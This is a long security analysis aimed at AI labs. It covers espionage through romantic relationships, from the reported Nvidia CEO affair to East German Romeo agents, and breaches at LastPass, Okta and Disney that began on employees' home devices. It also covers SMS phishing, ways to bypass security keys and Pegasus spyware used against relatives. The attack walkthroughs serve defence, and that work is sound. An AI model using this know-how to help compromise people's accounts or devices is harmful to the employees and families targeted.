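Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, is a Chinese business executive. In March 2023 she became managing director of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026), she gave up her directorship by that November but reportedly continued to act as a leader of the company and introduced herself as its chief executive as late as August 2025. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

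People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the two met at an Nvidia event in California in early 2024. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's affair* (2026), they met through Kang Wei, who had known Jensen Huang for about ten years. Kang was Alice Huang's business partner, and people often introduced him as her husband. Photographs show the pair at industry gatherings in Taipei in June 2024 and May 2025.

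Nobody has said publicly when the relationship became intimate. The date matters because Megaspeed began buying Nvidia equipment on a large scale around June 2024. By February 2026, a sister company in Malaysia had bought at least $4.8 billion worth. The relationship may have grown out of the business between the two companies, or it may have helped Megaspeed get chips, although a customer with billions to spend would not have needed an affair to get Nvidia's attention.

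US rules restrict exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 on suspicion of helping China get around these rules. An official who visited one of its data centres in Malaysia saw Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which raised doubts about whether anyone meant to install it there. Ma (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage* that Megaspeed has denied smuggling. The company said in November that it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls, according to the timeline *AI and spies* (2026).

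### What officials say and what others dispute

US agencies were monitoring Alice Huang's communications when they came across an American citizen, whom they later identified as Jensen Huang. Officials who saw the intelligence thought their relationship was romantic. People who know the intelligence reports said Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. They also said there was evidence that Kang had worked with the ministry. The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, adds that neither of them responded to requests for comment.

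The operation reportedly aimed to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to get Nvidia to push for more Chinese access to them. Surveillance reportedly showed Alice Huang passing information to China, but the public accounts do not describe the information. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "entirely baseless vilification and smearing".

Jensen Huang first described the relationship as normal customer dealings. On 8 November he told Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming anyone. The New York Times reported that he had also told the board he had been intimate with the executive whom US intelligence had identified. According to Ma, the board said it knew of nothing to suggest that the affair had harmed national security or exposed Nvidia's secrets. That statement is weak evidence because the board made it on the day it announced its inquiry.

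On 1 December Huang told a House panel behind closed doors that he had never given Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, 2026). *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a softer denial, that he does not believe he did. The softer denial is easier to accept, since few people could be certain of everything they had said to a lover. The top Republicans on two House committees were not satisfied, and one of them spoke of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026).

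President Trump has questioned whether Alice Huang was a spy. His advisers had told him about the intelligence at least twice before the story broke, and both times he played it down and made clear he did not want to intervene. Officials said he saw Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market, so his doubts may have had little to do with the quality of the intelligence. The unnamed officials may have their own motives, such as wanting tighter export controls.

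### The resignation and the return

Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's announcement gave no reason, but press accounts attribute the resignation to a New York Times report, published the day before, about a separate relationship with an Nvidia employee. Nobody has linked that relationship to a foreign service, so the resignation is not evidence that the board had found espionage.

On 23 November the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back, only days after its chair had said that it did not intend to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board said that input from the US government had left it confident that he posed no security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*). Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). But someone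 may be a useful source without breaking any law if he confides in a lover without knowing that she works for a spy agency.

### What a relationship gives without any theft

A partner hears about work without having to ask. If a researcher starts working weekends, complains about a new manager or cancels a holiday, the partner can guess that a training run is close or that a team is unhappy. An intelligence service seeking recruits would value the names of unhappy colleagues. The head of a chip company knows roughly how many chips the frontier labs have ordered and when they will arrive, which would help a rival estimate the size and timing of the labs' next models. There is no public evidence that Huang discussed this with Alice Huang.

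A partner also gets introductions. An executive who dines with the head of Nvidia looks more credible to lenders and suppliers. A lab employee's new girlfriend meets the employee's colleagues at parties, and they trust her because a friend brought her.

Influence is much harder to detect, as Huang's views on China illustrate. He has argued for years that American companies should be allowed to compete there, and Nvidia has had an obvious commercial reason to want this since the first major restrictions in 2022. He lobbied harder in 2025, and Trump loosened some of the rules. The reported contacts with the ministry began that spring, but the new administration was also deciding then what Nvidia could sell. Mollman cautions that this timing does not establish that Alice Huang influenced him. If an intelligence service only encourages someone to do what he already wants, even he may not be able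 to tell whether it made a difference. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were about Nvidia's chip sales and the government's failure to stop them, not the affair (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

A secret affair can also be used for blackmail. None of the published reports describes a threat against Huang, and his admission removed most of the leverage the affair could have given anyone. Employees are likewise harder to blackmail if they can tell a security officer about an affair without losing their jobs.

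Controls on model weights do little against any of this, because the partner never needs to touch a lab's systems.

### The defensive briefing that Huang did not get

A defensive briefing is an official warning to someone whom a foreign intelligence service may be targeting. The FBI usually gives these briefings in the United States. A briefing may be general or name the person to be wary of. The recipient can then end the contact, be more careful about what they say or help investigators.

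US officials never warned Jensen Huang about Alice Huang, and they have not publicly explained why. They may have feared that he would tell her, revealing that the government was monitoring her. Investigators also had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the Megaspeed investigation, so warning its chief executive could have tipped off a company they might later accuse. The president's wish to stay out of the matter may also have played a role.

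These are reasonable grounds for delay, but the delay left Huang without an official reason to be careful while Alice Huang, according to the same intelligence, stayed in touch with the ministry. Officials could have given him a vaguer warning, for example that Chinese intelligence was interested in people around Nvidia's Asian customers. This would have revealed less about the surveillance, though he might have ignored it.

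A lab therefore shouldn't assume that the government will warn it. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided. A lab can at least agree with the FBI in advance on whom to call if the person at risk is its chief executive.

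### East Germany's Romeo agents

The best-documented romantic programme targeted people far less prominent than Huang. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service for more than three decades, sent male agents, whom the press called Romeos, to court women in West German ministries, in party offices and at NATO. Many of the women were secretaries. They typed, copied and filed their bosses' papers, and few people considered them a security risk.

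An agent with a false identity would meet a woman on holiday or at a language course and might wait months before asking for anything. One agent, Herbert Schröter, met Gerda Osterrieder in Paris in the 1960s, and she later passed him telegrams from the West German foreign ministry. In 1973, under another name, he met Dagmar Kahlig-Scheffler on holiday in Bulgaria. She went on to work in the office of Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, and the service staged a sham wedding for the couple in East Berlin. Police arrested her in 1977, and a court sentenced her to more than four years in prison. A background check that looked only for relationships that began after she started the job would have missed him.

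Some of the women did not know which country they were helping. In his memoir *Man Without a Face* (1997), Wolf describes a NATO interpreter who believed her lover worked for Danish intelligence. When she wanted to confess her spying to a priest, Wolf's service supplied a fake one.

West German authorities prosecuted roughly 40 women over four decades. The number of recruits is unknown because the East German service destroyed most of its files in 1989 and 1990. Gabriele Gast, an analyst rather than a secretary, was probably its greatest success. She fell in love with an East German officer in 1968 while doing research for her doctorate, joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1973 and passed on its reports until shortly before her arrest in 1990. Approaches that failed left much less evidence, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often the method worked.

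An agent using this method might spend years on one woman. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can build trust over weeks of messages. If they can, the early stages could take much less of an agent's time.

In the 1970s, West German counterintelligence exposed a number of East German agents without investigating secretaries' love lives. Many agents posed as West Germans returning from abroad, so officers searched residents' registers for people with that kind of history and checked whether their stories were true. Wolf withdrew some of the agents who had not been exposed.

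### OpenAI's training and the problem of suspicion

OpenAI warns its staff that spies may approach them, including sexually, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026). The company's security briefings include a story about an American diplomat, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. In the story, Russian intelligence sent a woman with champagne to the diplomat's hotel room, and later tried other women and then men. No one has published evidence that the training changes how employees behave.

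Staff can learn from the story that a service may use agents of either sex. But a stranger at a hotel door with champagne is easy to recognize as a trap, and someone who has heard only that story might not suspect a pleasant customer who becomes a friend and then a lover. Gast's case would be a better training example, because for years her relationship would have looked ordinary to her friends.

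Some object that such warnings teach people to suspect women and foreign-born partners. This is a real risk, especially in a field where many researchers and their partners were born in China. Suppose 1,000 employees of a lab have a partner born abroad, and one of these partners works for a foreign service. If the lab suspects all 1,000 partners, it is wrong about 999. It would also miss an agent who poses as a local, as many of Wolf's did. Those agents were men, so a warning about seductive women would not have helped the secretaries.

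That is a good argument against profiling partners, but a weaker one against training. Without training, employees would rely on what they know from films, which mostly show beautiful foreign women. A lab can instead describe behaviour, such as a partner who keeps asking about unpublished work, wants to meet particular colleagues, has a past that nobody can confirm, or suggests a paid favour for a friend. Most people who do one of these things are harmless, and curiosity about a partner's job is normal. A request for documents or a login is much harder to explain innocently.

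Governments require some people with security clearances to report certain partners. A lab that copied this rule would collect a lot of private information but, without a government's investigators, could check little of it. It would do better to give staff someone to talk to in confidence, preferably outside their management, because the employees most vulnerable to blackmail over an affair may be the ones who least want their manager to hear about it.

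## Breaches that began on home computers and personal accounts

An attacker can exploit an employee's private life without meeting the employee or anyone close to them. Between 2022 and 2024, intruders got into the systems of LastPass, Okta and Disney with passwords or login sessions that employees had kept on a home computer or in a personal account. Company reports, a British regulator's investigation and a guilty plea show unusually clearly how these breaches happened.

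### LastPass, 2022

LastPass makes a password manager, a program that keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault that opens with a single master password. The company does not know the master passwords, so it cannot read the passwords customers save, but it keeps backups of the vaults, along with customers' contact details, in cloud storage rented from Amazon.

To copy and read those backups, a thief needed an access key for the storage and an encryption key for the data. LastPass had also encrypted the encryption key, so the thief needed a third key to unlock it. Only four senior engineers had the third key, which they kept in their own work vaults, according to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

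In August 2022 an intruder took over a software developer's company laptop and copied 14 of LastPass's roughly 200 source code repositories. The repositories contained an encrypted copy of the encryption key for the company's backups. LastPass believed the backups were safe because another key needed to read them was stored elsewhere. Investigators never learned how the intruder got into the laptop, partly because the intruder had covered their tracks.

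LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (2023) that the attacker used information from this first theft to choose targets for a second. Because the company's data centres were well protected, the attacker went after one of the four engineers, according to a LastPass statement quoted in Computer Weekly. Nobody has said publicly why the attacker chose this engineer, though his home computer may have been the easiest to break into.

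The engineer used that computer for private purposes but also opened his work vault on it. It ran an outdated version of Plex Media Server, a program for streaming films and music at home. That version had a flaw, catalogued in 2020, that let an outsider run commands on the machine. On 12 August, a day after an Amazon alert had revealed the first intrusion, the attacker used the flaw to install a keylogger, which records what someone types. The keylogger captured the engineer's master password when he typed it.

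LastPass gave its employees a free premium account for their private passwords. Many linked it to their work account, which the company encouraged, so that one master password opened both. The attacker could therefore capture that master password when the engineer looked up a private password at home, even if the engineer did no work there.

LastPass also required a one-time code as a second login factor. But once a user has entered a code, a service can store a small file called a cookie on the computer to mark it as trusted, and then stop requiring codes there. The attacker copied this cookie from the engineer's computer and used it to get past the second factor without a code.

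LastPass let employees open their work vaults in a web browser on any computer, even though keys to its customers' data were stored in them. It had stricter rules for its internal network, which employees could reach from outside only with a company laptop, company software and a second factor.

Between 16 and 18 August, LastPass replaced the access keys for its storage as a precaution. This did not lock the attacker out, apparently because the engineer's vault held the new key too. The attacker exported the vault's contents on 20 August and kept copying customer data until 22 September.

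Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on 15 October, when the attacker tried something the stolen account did not normally do. LastPass had recently separated from its sister company, GoTo, and the alert went to a mailing list that still consisted of GoTo staff and one LastPass director. The recipients were confused about who should investigate, and LastPass's security team did not hear of the alert until 2 November.

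### What the LastPass thief got

The backups contained the vaults of all of LastPass's millions of customers, including more than 100,000 businesses. In the UK alone, the attacker took the unencrypted email and internet addresses of 1,631,410 people and the encrypted vaults of 1,216,107. The usernames and passwords in the vaults stayed encrypted, but the website addresses were not, so the attacker could see where a customer had accounts.

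A thief with a copy of a vault can try to guess its master password for as long as he likes. The ICO has seen no evidence that anyone got into the stolen vaults this way. However, a cryptocurrency investigator known as ZachXBT found that hackers stole $12.38 million from LastPass users on 16 and 17 December 2024, according to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*. Both can be true, because a thief would guess passwords on his own computers, where neither LastPass nor the regulator could observe it. But tracing stolen coins doesn't show how the thief got the passwords, so the link to the breach is plausible but unproven.

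The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half what it first proposed. It rated the failings as low in seriousness, partly because the vaults had remained encrypted. A lab would lack this second layer of protection if its storage key alone could decrypt its model weights.

The five weeks of copying are also relevant to labs. A frontier model's size slows a thief down, but this helps only if someone notices the copying before it finishes.

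### Okta, 2023

Okta runs login systems for other companies. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the username and password of a service account were saved to that profile. Chrome can sync saved passwords to every device that uses the same profile. The service account, which was meant for software rather than a person, could view and update customers' support cases.

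Okta's security chief, David Bradbury (2023), concluded in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had most likely obtained the password by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device. Okta did not say which, so the break-in to a personal account or device is an informed inference. Okta configured and monitored the laptop.

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, the intruder had access to files belonging to 134 Okta customers, fewer than 1% of the total. Some were recordings of browser traffic that customers had sent to help Okta solve technical problems. These recordings contained session tokens, which a website issues after login so that the user does not have to log in again for every page. Someone who copies a valid token can often use the account without a password. The intruder used some of these tokens to take over sessions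 at five customers, including the security companies Cloudflare and BeyondTrust.

Okta's customers noticed signs of the breach before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta at first suspected that 1Password had been hit by malware or phishing. For two weeks Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads because they were searching for files opened through support cases. The intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. The investigators found those entries only after BeyondTrust, another customer, gave them an IP address to search for.

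BeyondTrust's own rules on who could use an administrator account and how stopped the intruder's first attempt with a stolen session, according to Tech Newsday's *Okta customers' data exposed in support system breach*. The intruder still managed a few limited actions.

Weeks later Okta found that the intruder had also downloaded a list of everyone who used its support system. Bradbury explained in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the list gave only a name and an email address for nearly all of them. Many were administrators of their companies' login systems, and the list could help someone choose whom to deceive next. Customers in two high-security environments for US government work were not on the list because Okta ran a separate support system for them.

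### Disney, 2024

The Disney breach began with a free program for making AI images. Ryan Kramer, a Californian in his twenties, posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub and elsewhere in early 2024. According to 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty*, it was an extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion. A Disney employee who was trying out AI tools installed it on his home computer. It made images as advertised, but it also gave Kramer access to the computer.

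The employee kept private and work logins in a personal password manager that was not protected by a second factor. It also generated the one-time codes for many of his other accounts. Anyone who opened it therefore had both the password and the second factor for those accounts (The Wall Street Journal, *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool*, 2025). Kramer also took session cookies from the computer, including one for Disney's Slack, which staff used for messages.

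In May 2024 Kramer downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Slack channels, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee’s Computer*. In July he threatened the employee while posing as a Russian activist group. When he got no answer, he published the data, which contained more than 44 million messages. They included revenue figures, customer information and employees' passport numbers. He also published the employee's logins, and strangers used them to take over accounts belonging to the employee and his family. In May 2026 a court sentenced Kramer to 15 months in prison, MyNewsLA reported.

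The employee seems to have been an accidental victim, since Kramer admitted getting into the computers of at least two other people who had installed the program. But the program was bait for people who like to experiment with AI software, and many lab employees do that at home. A similar theft from a lab could expose months of discussion about training methods, even if the lab protected its model weights well.

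Disney apparently learned of the theft only in July, when the employee reported Kramer's messages. Its security team found nothing suspicious on his work laptop and told him to check his own devices. His antivirus program had missed the malware, but a second program found it almost immediately. In such a case, a lab could offer to examine the employee's home computer, if it promised not to look at anything unrelated.

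Staff would need to trust that promise. Disney fired the employee less than two weeks after he reported the hack, citing misconduct it said it had found on his work laptop. He denies the misconduct. Even if the dismissal was justified, colleagues who heard about it might hesitate to report a problem on their own computers.

### How a private infection reaches work

In all three cases, work credentials ended up where the employer could not protect them. At Okta, the saved password left a work laptop through a personal browser profile. The LastPass engineer opened his work vault on a home computer, with a master password he also used privately. The Disney employee had saved his work logins in a personal password manager and was logged in to Slack on the computer that had the malware.

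Criminals have automated the theft of logins with infostealers, malicious software that copies saved passwords and login sessions from a computer. The software often hides in free downloads, and its operators sell what it collects. Stolen logins played a part in nearly 40% of financially motivated intrusions in 2024, about twice the share in 2022, according to figures from Google's Mandiant group cited by The Wall Street Journal. The figures exclude espionage and include logins stolen in other ways.

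None of the three breaches is a pure infostealer case. The LastPass attacker needed a keylogger because the master password was not saved anywhere, and nobody has said publicly what happened to the Okta employee's account or device. The trade in stolen logins still matters to labs because a spy interested in one lab could buy a login that a criminal had collected by chance, without contacting the employee.

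If a family shares one user account on a computer, malware that a teenager installs with a game can copy what a parent has saved in the browser. Separate user accounts help, unless the teenager can approve software that takes control of the whole machine. Syncing may also copy a work password saved in a personal profile to an old tablet that only the children use.

This risk follows from how the software works, but there is little published evidence of how often it leads to a breach. Nobody has publicly blamed a relative for any of these three breaches. The safest arrangement is to keep work logins off shared computers, because that doesn't depend on every family member being careful.

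### The accounts of John Brennan and James Clapper

An attacker may not need malware if they can fool a company that runs a personal account. In October 2015 Kane Gamble, a British teenager, pretended to be John Brennan, then director of the CIA, got into his Verizon phone account, and changed the PIN and security questions. The next day he used Skype to pose as Brennan again and start a password reset on his AOL email account, according to the sentencing remarks of the Crown Court at Leicester (2018). Gamble also had Brennan's social security number, had got into his iCloud account, and boasted of having his email contacts.

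Gamble belonged to a group called Crackas With Attitude, which also targeted Brennan's wife. Couples often share a phone contract, a photo library or a recovery email address, so an attacker can use facts from one partner's account to impersonate the other. SecurityWeek reported that other victims included James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, and senior people at the FBI and the White House. The hackers published victims' personal details and harassed them by phone.

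The group targeted more than ten people, who lost over $1.5 million in total, according to Federal Times' *Cracka sentenced for hacking top federal officials* (2017). It also got into a confidential government database, but it is unclear whether a personal account helped. One American member received five years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Man Sentenced to 5 Years for Hacking Conspiracy*, and another received two.

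Brennan and Clapper ran agencies with some of the strictest security rules in the world, but those rules did not cover private companies' customer service desks. Controls on work computers would not have stopped Gamble. Lab employees can limit the damage by keeping work out of personal email and by not relying on security questions whose answers are in public records. Their partners need the same precautions. Even an inbox with no work documents can help an attacker profile an employee by revealing their friends and colleagues.

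### What each control stops, and what it costs staff

The controls in the table act at different points in an attack, and several are much cheaper for staff than others.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs staff |
|---|---|---|
| Work accounts open only on managed devices | Malware on a home computer copying a usable work login | Carrying a second laptop and phone; no quick look at work from a private computer |
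| No personal browser profiles on work computers | Work passwords syncing to a private account | No private bookmarks or saved passwords at work |
| Keys held in hardware | Copying a key out of a vault or off a disk | Carrying a token and keeping a spare; delays after losing one |
| Short sessions tied to a device or network | Using a copied session later or from somewhere else | Frequent logins, and more of them when travelling |
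| Separate machines for access to weights | Getting from an everyday laptop to the weights | Two computers, slower transfers of files, less work from home |

A rule that staff must use managed devices is much stronger if the login system enforces it. Otherwise, someone who has copied a password and a trusted-device cookie can log in from his own computer, as the LastPass attacker did. The ICO concluded that limiting the engineers' work vaults to managed devices would have made the theft much less likely but not impossible. The first LastPass victim was using a company laptop, so company devices can be compromised too.

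LastPass banned linked accounts in May 2023 and finished giving every employee a company phone at the end of 2024, more than two years after the breach. Its staff may no longer use work devices for personal tasks or, with few exceptions, use personal devices for work. Without linked accounts, the attacker would have had to stay hidden until the engineer typed his work password. This would have given LastPass more time to detect the intrusion, though perhaps not enough. As of November 2025, LastPass still let business customers require their own employees to link personal accounts to work ones.

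Blocking personal browser profiles is the least disruptive measure for staff, and Okta did this on its laptops after the breach. An employee can still type a work password into a personal password manager at home, but a lab can remove most of the temptation by supplying a separate work password manager that opens only on managed devices.

A physical security key makes a login resistant to phishing, but malware can still copy the session that begins after the login. A company can protect a decryption key, like the one in the four LastPass vaults, with a hardware security module, a device that decrypts data without releasing the key. An intruder with an engineer's access might still use the module to decrypt data, but could not take the key, and the company could log each request or require a second person to approve it.

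Okta now ends administrators' sessions after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity, unless a customer changes these defaults. It can also require a new login if a session moves to a different network. Such limits would have made stolen cookies less useful to Kramer, who had access to the Disney employee's computer for weeks at least. They do much less against an intruder who is still on the machine when its owner logs in again.

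Separate machines for weight access are the most burdensome of these controls, but only the people who handle weights directly need them. They also address the weakness exploited in the first LastPass theft, in which the intruder followed a developer into the company's systems from an everyday work laptop. A machine without email, web browsing or outside software gives an intruder far fewer ways in.

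None of these measures limits what an intruder can reach with a stolen login. One employee's Slack account gave Kramer access to thousands of channels, many more than anyone could need for a job. When the ICO announced the LastPass fine, it advised employers to restrict access to specific groups of users where they find a risk (*Password manager provider fined* (2025)). At a lab, researchers would then have to ask before joining another team's channel. Many would find that annoying, since they learn a lot by reading what other teams are doing, so a lab might apply the rule only to channels that discuss unpublished training methods.

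## Attacks on the phones of employees and their relatives

Anyone who knows a phone number can send it a message, so a phone is easier for an attacker to reach than a home computer. In 2022 criminals used text messages to collect work logins from staff at more than a hundred companies. In Catalonia, someone infected the phones of politicians and activists, and of their wives, parents and assistants, with spyware that its maker says it sells only to governments.

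### The 0ktapus campaign

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages on their work and private phones within a minute. The messages linked to a copy of Cloudflare's Okta login page. The attacker had registered the page's domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect. Cloudflare (2022) reported that some employees' relatives also received messages.

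A relative without a Cloudflare account had no useful credentials to enter on that page. The attackers may have reached relatives because their numbers were outdated or came from a phone company's customer list on which several relatives shared one contract. Cloudflare could not determine where the numbers came from and found no sign that its staff directory had been breached. The attackers had first targeted mobile operators and could have collected numbers there, according to *0ktapus campaign*, the report by the security company Group-IB that gave the operation its name.

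Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried them on the real login page, but the page also required a physical security key. Employees began reporting the messages almost at once, and eight minutes later the security team had warned the whole company. More than 90% of the reports the team receives turn out to be harmless, but Cloudflare encourages staff to keep sending them. It did not reprimand the three employees.

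The same method worked at Twilio, a company that sends texts and makes calls for other businesses. In mid-July, attackers posing as the IT department sent hundreds of messages to current and former employees, saying for example that a password had expired. Some employees entered their logins, which the attackers used to open internal tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says the attack affected 209 of the company's more than 270,000 customers and 93 of the roughly 75 million users of Authy, its app for generating one-time codes. The attackers registered extra devices to those 93 accounts, which could have let them generate the users' codes.

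Twilio also delivered login codes by text for some of Okta's customers. Okta switched to another provider after the breach, according to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*. The security of a code sent by text therefore depends on the company that delivers it as well as the person who receives it.

Group-IB found 169 fake websites and 9,931 stolen logins, 5,441 of them with a one-time code. It could identify 136 affected organizations, 114 of them in the United States. These figures measure stolen logins rather than successful break-ins. For example, Group-IB counts Cloudflare among the victims, although the attackers never reached its systems.

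### Why a security key stopped the attackers

A one-time code is a short number that an app generates or a company sends by text, and it usually expires within a minute or so. The fake page got around it like this:

1. The employee typed a username and password, and the page forwarded them to the attacker at once through the messaging service Telegram.
2. The attacker entered them on the real login page, which asked for a code.
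3. The fake page asked the employee for the code and forwarded that too.
4. The attacker entered the code before it expired.

The code shows that whoever enters it has the employee's phone or just got the code from someone who does. It does not identify the website where the employee typed it, so the real site cannot detect that it came through a fake one.

When an employee registers a security key with a site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. The site stores the public one, and the private one stays inside the key. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser adds the address of the page the employee has open. The key signs the result with the private number it created for that address, and the site uses the public number to check the signature.

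A security key has no private key for a fake page's address, and the real site would reject a signature that included that address. Forwarding the real site's challenge does not help the attacker, because the browser still adds the fake address to the data being signed. The employee does not have to notice that the page is fake, which is a great advantage when a message arrives late in the evening.

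Cloudflare's logs show that the attacker had the right passwords but failed at the security key. This is good evidence that the key prevented a breach, although two companies are a small sample and Cloudflare also reacted quickly. In a study Google published in 2019, codes sent by text stopped 76% of targeted attacks and security keys stopped all of them. Twilio issued keys to all its employees after the breach.

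Criminals still use the older method because many companies accept codes. *Special Alert*, by the security company Silent Push, describes a 2026 campaign in which people operated the fake pages live to target login accounts at more than 100 large organizations.

### Ways around a security key

Fake sites can steal session cookies as well as passwords. ThaiCERT's *BigBear 2.0 Phishing Service Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA to Impersonate Account Access* (2026) describes a service that sits between the user and Microsoft's real site and copies the cookie after the user completes the second login step. Researchers found 5,137 stolen records from it. A security key stops this attack because the login fails at the wrong address, but it does not stop infostealers on the user's computer.

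A key also gives little protection if the site offers a weaker alternative. An attacker can claim to have lost the key and ask for a code by text, or use the fake page to tell the employee that the key is not working. The company has to turn off the alternatives for its staff.

Some systems ask the user to approve a login by tapping a button on a phone. In 2022 an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password got into the company's systems by sending repeated requests until the contractor accepted one. Some services also let a user log in on a device such as a television by typing a short code on the service's website. An attacker can start this kind of login on his own machine and persuade an employee to enter the code. The employee's security key works normally because the website is genuine, but the attacker's machine gets the session. A lab can disable code logins for nearly everyone.

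Callers posing as IT staff have persuaded employees to "update" their login settings on a fake site, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Vishing to Impersonate IT Staff, Steal MFA Tokens* (2026), which summarizes findings by Google's Mandiant group. The callers then registered their own devices as the employees' second factor, which can let them back into an account long after the call. A company can prevent this by requiring an existing security key to add a new device.

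An attacker can also call the help desk directly and pose as the employee. In a 2025 lawsuit, the consumer goods company Clorox alleges that its help desk contractor, Cognizant, gave a hacker passwords and reset login protections without checking who was calling. Cognizant denies responsibility. Because software can now clone voices, a familiar voice is poor proof of identity. The help desk could instead call the employee back on a number it already has and ask a manager to confirm the request. It could also require anyone with access to model weights to collect a replacement key in person.

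### Recovery through a relative

Most personal accounts let people reset a forgotten password, often through a phone number or email address. Many people use one that belongs to a partner or parent.

Suppose a researcher protects her email with a security key but lists her father's email address for recovery. His email password is the same one he used on an old shopping site, and criminals stole it from that site years ago. An attacker who gets into the father's email can ask to recover the researcher's account and read the message that arrives. The provider may add a delay or ask further questions, but the attacker doesn't need her security key. The attacker may instead persuade her father to read out a code by claiming that she is locked out and needs it urgently.

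In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move someone's number to a SIM card he controls, so that the victim's calls and texts go to him. BNN Bloomberg reported that the hackers behind similar attacks on telecom companies in 2022 were particularly interested in SIM swapping, but it was unclear whether the same group breached Twilio. If a couple uses one partner's number to recover both partners' accounts, a single swap puts both partners' accounts at risk.

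The best replacement for a recovery number is a second security key, kept somewhere safe. A relative can still serve as a recovery contact if their account is equally well protected and both people agree never to pass on a code without speaking first. Work accounts should not use a private phone or email for recovery, since the employer cannot protect either.

### Spyware in Catalonia

Spyware such as Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without the victim's help, unlike a text message that asks for a password. It can then read messages, copy photos and switch on the microphone. *CatalanGate* (2022), by The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, provides the most detailed public evidence that attackers use such spyware against relatives. The study covers people linked to the Catalan independence movement.

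The researchers examined phones for traces of Pegasus, with the owners' consent. They also collected more than 200 text messages with malicious links, many of which led to servers they had already tied to NSO. They found 65 people who had been targeted with spyware. Of these, 63 were targeted with Pegasus and four with a product of another company, Candiru, including two targeted with both. The researchers confirmed Pegasus infections on the phones of 51 of the 63. The other 12 had received Pegasus messages, but the researchers could not confirm an infection, in some cases because the phone was gone.

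Many messages were personalized. One software developer received a fake boarding pass for a flight he had booked, and another message containing part of his tax number. Training people to distrust links would not have stopped all the attacks, because some used zero-click exploits, which infect a phone without the owner doing anything.

The study gives several examples of relational targeting, which the researchers also call "off-centre" targeting. They counted up to eleven such targets around Carles Puigdemont, the former Catalan president, including his wife and members of his staff. In another case, someone infected the phone of an activist's wife shortly before he was due to make his final statement at trial. She was also a journalist, so the attacker may have been interested in her own work.

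The clearest example involves Elies Campo, who had worked for the messaging company Telegram and lived in the United States. Most Pegasus customers are reportedly not allowed to attack American numbers, and the researchers found no Pegasus on his phone. His parents, both doctors with Spanish numbers, became targets on the day he flew back to Spain. Neither was politically active. One of the infected phones belonged to the hospital where his father worked, which also put patients' information at risk.

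An attacker who cannot get into an employee's phone can still learn a good deal from a parent's phone. It holds the family's messages and travel plans, and its microphone can pick up what the employee says about work at dinner. It may also receive recovery codes for the employee's accounts.

Campo later helped recruit participants for the study and coauthored it, which is a reason to want independent checks. Amnesty International's *Spain* (2022) reports that its own specialists found evidence of Pegasus in all four cases they reviewed, out of 51 confirmed cases. The Citizen Lab later corrected one case in which it had confused two people with the same initials. Because participants came largely through political and civil groups, the study cannot show what share of Catalan activists were attacked. It probably missed many victims, since about 80% of Spanish phones ran Android and the researchers'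 tools worked much better on iPhones.

### What NSO and Spain said

NSO called the reports by the Citizen Lab and Amnesty "inaccurate and unsubstantiated" and said the allegations could not involve its products "for technological and contractual reasons" (KSAT, 2022). Spain's government denied any illegal spying and said it had "nothing to hide", but would not say whether courts had approved surveillance (Malay Mail, 2022).

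The Citizen Lab did not firmly attribute the attacks to a government, but it found strong circumstantial evidence linking them to the Spanish authorities. Spain has since admitted part of the surveillance. In May 2022 the head of its intelligence agency, the CNI, reportedly told a closed parliamentary committee that the agency had watched 18 people with a judge's approval (The Irish Times' *Spanish intelligence service confirms it spied on Catalan leaders*). They included Pere Aragonès, then the Catalan president. According to ElNacional.cat, she also said the agency had spied on Puigdemont's family and people around him. If that is accurate, the surveillance of his family was deliberate. The government dismissed her days later.

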